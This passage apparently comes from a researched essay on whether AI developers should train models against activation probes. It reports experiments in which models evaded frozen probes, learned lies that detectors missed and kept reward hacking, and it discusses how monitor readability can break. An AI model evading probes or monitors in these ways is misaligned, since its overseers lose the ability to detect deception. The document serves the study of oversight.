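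In reply, Schoen explains why internals might deserve more caution than text, but treats internals as a single source of evidence. Nanda objects to this because non-linear probes may still work if linear ones stop working, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Nanda argues more specifically that gradient descent tends to find the solution that is easiest to learn. The penalty has to be very robust if the model can do well on its task only by evading it, but if the model could also do well by behaving as the developer wants, evading the penalty only has to be harder than learning that behaviour.

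The experiments support part of this. Wehner and Fritz's Gemma model had no good alternative to toxic text, because its task was to predict toxic comments, and the penalty barely reduced its toxicity. In the Qwen3 experiments, the deception probe missed so many hacks that hacking still earned more reward than trying to solve the problem, and most runs ended in hacking.

However, having a good alternative to an unwanted behavior doesn't ensure that a model will adopt it. In the harmfulness experiments, the loss didn't reward harmful answers, yet models trained against frozen probes kept giving them because shifting the activations was easier. The answers became much less harmful only when the probes were refitted during training, so that shifting the activations was no longer an easy way to avoid detection.

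Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that simply feeding interpretability results into a language model's training is almost certainly a bad idea, but defends an arrangement modelled on the brain. Byrnes argues that people update their beliefs according to how well those beliefs predict events, while rewards change only their desires. For example, believing that a friend is suffering can feel bad without the feeling directly changing the belief.

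Rewards from a frozen copy partly resemble this, because training can't alter the activations that the probe reads. Byrnes adds a caveat that applies to both. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the reward teaches it to repeat the plan. Cundy and Gleave's models similarly learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

### Freezing the probe or refitting it

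Nanda considers refitting a probe during training, for example every 100 steps, riskier than freezing it. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. Repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable, and Nanda expects that it eventually will. Nanda also expects refitting to make training more effective, which would give developers a reason to choose it despite the risk.

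One commenter replied that when a concept moves to another direction where a linear probe can still find it, this is no evidence that the model will next adopt a form that linear probes can't read. The concept may keep moving in the same way.

The 2026 results support Nanda on frozen probes, since fresh probes detected harmfulness about as well after the training as before it. They also support Nanda on effectiveness. Training against frozen probes reduced harmfulness only modestly, while refitting the probes worked far better. Frozen probes were therefore safer for later auditing but less useful for reducing harmfulness.

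Evidence is mixed on whether training against a repeatedly refitted probe stops later probes from reading the concept. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* found that fresh linear probes still detected harmfulness and dishonesty after training against updated probes. The paper cites Mowshowitz and presents this result as evidence against a categorical ban, but agrees with Nanda that the risks need more study. In a small synthetic network, however, training against a repeatedly refitted probe left the concept hard for a later linear probe to find. Fel and colleagues also found that harmfulness was harder to monitor after training with updated probes than after training with rewards from a frozen copy.

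The easiest-route argument may explain some of this disagreement, since only the synthetic network needed the penalized feature for its task. The length of training could also matter. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 updates, with the probe refitted after each one. At Nanda's interval of 100 steps, 50 refits would take 5,000 updates, giving the model far more opportunity to change its representations. A short run can't refute Nanda's prediction, which is only that readability will break eventually.

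Nanda is less worried about using the probe's score as a reward than about passing a gradient through the probe. A commenter expects rewards to be worse, because a model trained with a gradient may learn to evade only that probe, while a model trained with rewards may learn to evade many. The experiments mostly show a difference in speed, with models learning to evade the probe in a few steps under a gradient and in hundreds under a reward. They don't show which method does more damage to other probes.

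Another comment cites reward models as a reassuring precedent. They often score an answer with a linear layer on their final activations, much as a probe would, and developers have trained against them for years without obvious harm to interpretability. But those activations normally belong to the reward model, not to the model being trained, so the precedent is weak evidence about penalizing a model's own activations.

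### How good the held-out test is

The case for reserving probes for testing also depends on how well they work. Nanda doesn't trust any existing lie detector, describes interpretability's role in Anthropic's published model assessments as experimental, and says no important decision depends on it. But Nanda considers misuse probes the one important use of model internals that researchers have demonstrated so far.

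The results for dishonesty support this doubt, because a fresh probe did poorly on MASK even before any penalty. A developer who holds such a probe back therefore has only a weak test for dishonesty. Harmfulness probes do much better, so researchers have measured more clearly how much a penalty weakens them. But losing these probes would matter less, because ordinary tests of a model's answers can also detect harmfulness.

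Today's deception probes may not be very useful as a held-out test, but better ones could be, and developers would want to be able to rely on them. Training one model with a penalty doesn't damage probes on a different model trained without it. The greater danger is that penalties will become routine before good deception probes exist, leaving no comparable unpenalized model to test them on.

Nanda also suspects that the purpose of the training matters. Using a model's internals to train it not to add needless error handling to its code would probably harm auditing less than using them to train it to be safe. Using them to prevent reward hacking falls somewhere between the two and might make deception in general harder to detect. None of the penalty experiments compares these uses.

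### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire, the interpretability company that ran the hallucination experiments with a frozen copy, wants to use internals much more widely. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes to control what a model learns from each training example. For instance, a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate language gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate, and the developer may want only the arithmetic.

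To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into many features that people or other models can label. For a feature with direction f and strength a, and a gradient g at the same token, the essay computes

average over tokens of a · (f·g)

This estimates how much the example would change the model's use of that feature. The developer could then choose which changes to keep.

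Goodfire says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because training still rewards pirate talk, so the model finds another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that work without "fighting backprop", or opposing what the model learns from the data. This is close to Nanda's easiest-route argument, and Nanda commented on Goodfire's essay before publication. Goodfire says that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't explain how one would solve the pirate example.

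It names three safeguards:

- When a probe supplies rewards, it reads a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that this held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.
- Developers use different interpretability tools for training and testing. Cheap tools such as sparse autoencoders would guide training, while slower ones, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model, would audit the result.
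- Any such method needs extensive testing before a developer uses it to train a frontier model.

The separation of tools is the least certain of these. Fresh linear probes lost only a little accuracy after training against non-linear ones, which is encouraging. But in Dingeto's story models, an objective based on verbal descriptions of activations also removed details that linear probes could previously read, even though the loss included no probe, so damage can spread from one tool to another. Goodfire also acknowledges that many tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts and could fail together.

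Critics in the forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* doubt that selecting parts of the gradient avoids the original problem. One argues that it would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand. That standard seems too strict, since partial control could still help when the wanted behaviour is easy to learn. But the objection is fair for deception, because a small unexplained part of the gradient might be enough to produce it.

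Goodfire also has money at stake. It announced this research programme together with a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Some critics suspect it plans to sell such methods to frontier developers. Nanda doubts this, partly because those developers could reproduce the work themselves. He thinks companies that fine-tune open models would be more likely customers. Much of the evidence for rewards from a frozen copy comes from Goodfire's own researchers, so independent replication is especially valuable.

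### What developers do now

A brief search found no 2026 statement from a major developer saying it trains production models on their activations or has ruled this out. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* estimates that little or no such training happens today, but this is its author's impression, not a developer's disclosure.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in Gemini that monitor activations for misuse, and a 2026 Anthropic system card (a report released with a new model) includes a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. Monitoring activations doesn't imply that developers use the results in the loss or the reward.

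The industry has at least a stated norm for chains of thought. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to avoid training chains of thought to look nice, all else being equal. A developer that wants to follow such a norm may still break it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to the training signal in Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One of these errors went unnoticed for a long time. Developers that adopt a rule against training on activations would need to check for the same kind of mistake.

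Schoen expects developers to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it makes models hide misbehaviour. Schoen thinks developers should bear the burden of proof. Nanda replies that outsiders could easily run the necessary experiments, but that showing some damage to a probe wouldn't be enough. Critics would also have to show that the training had failed to improve behaviour or that the damaged probe was important.

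How urgent this is depends partly on how much engineering work it requires. Nanda calls it a "massive pain" to use a model's internals in the highly optimized training systems of frontier developers, so he doesn't expect research in this area to lead to hasty adoption. Nanda concedes that adding the probe's score to the reward would be easier than using gradients, because a developer can run finished answers through the model again and score the activations. He still expects the extra complexity to put developers off. A commenter responds that the changes would take "at most a few days" and carry little risk, since a probe needs hardly any memory or computation.

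Nanda also thinks it would be very awkward to stop and refit a probe in the middle of a large run, but the commenter disagrees. In the harmfulness experiments, the model processed 1,500 labelled texts after every update but wrote only 16 answers for the penalty. In a run with many thousands of answers per update, processing the same 1,500 texts would add relatively little computation, so computation alone is unlikely to prevent refitting. If the software changes are also as simple as the commenter believes, developers could adopt refitting well before anyone has tested it in long runs.
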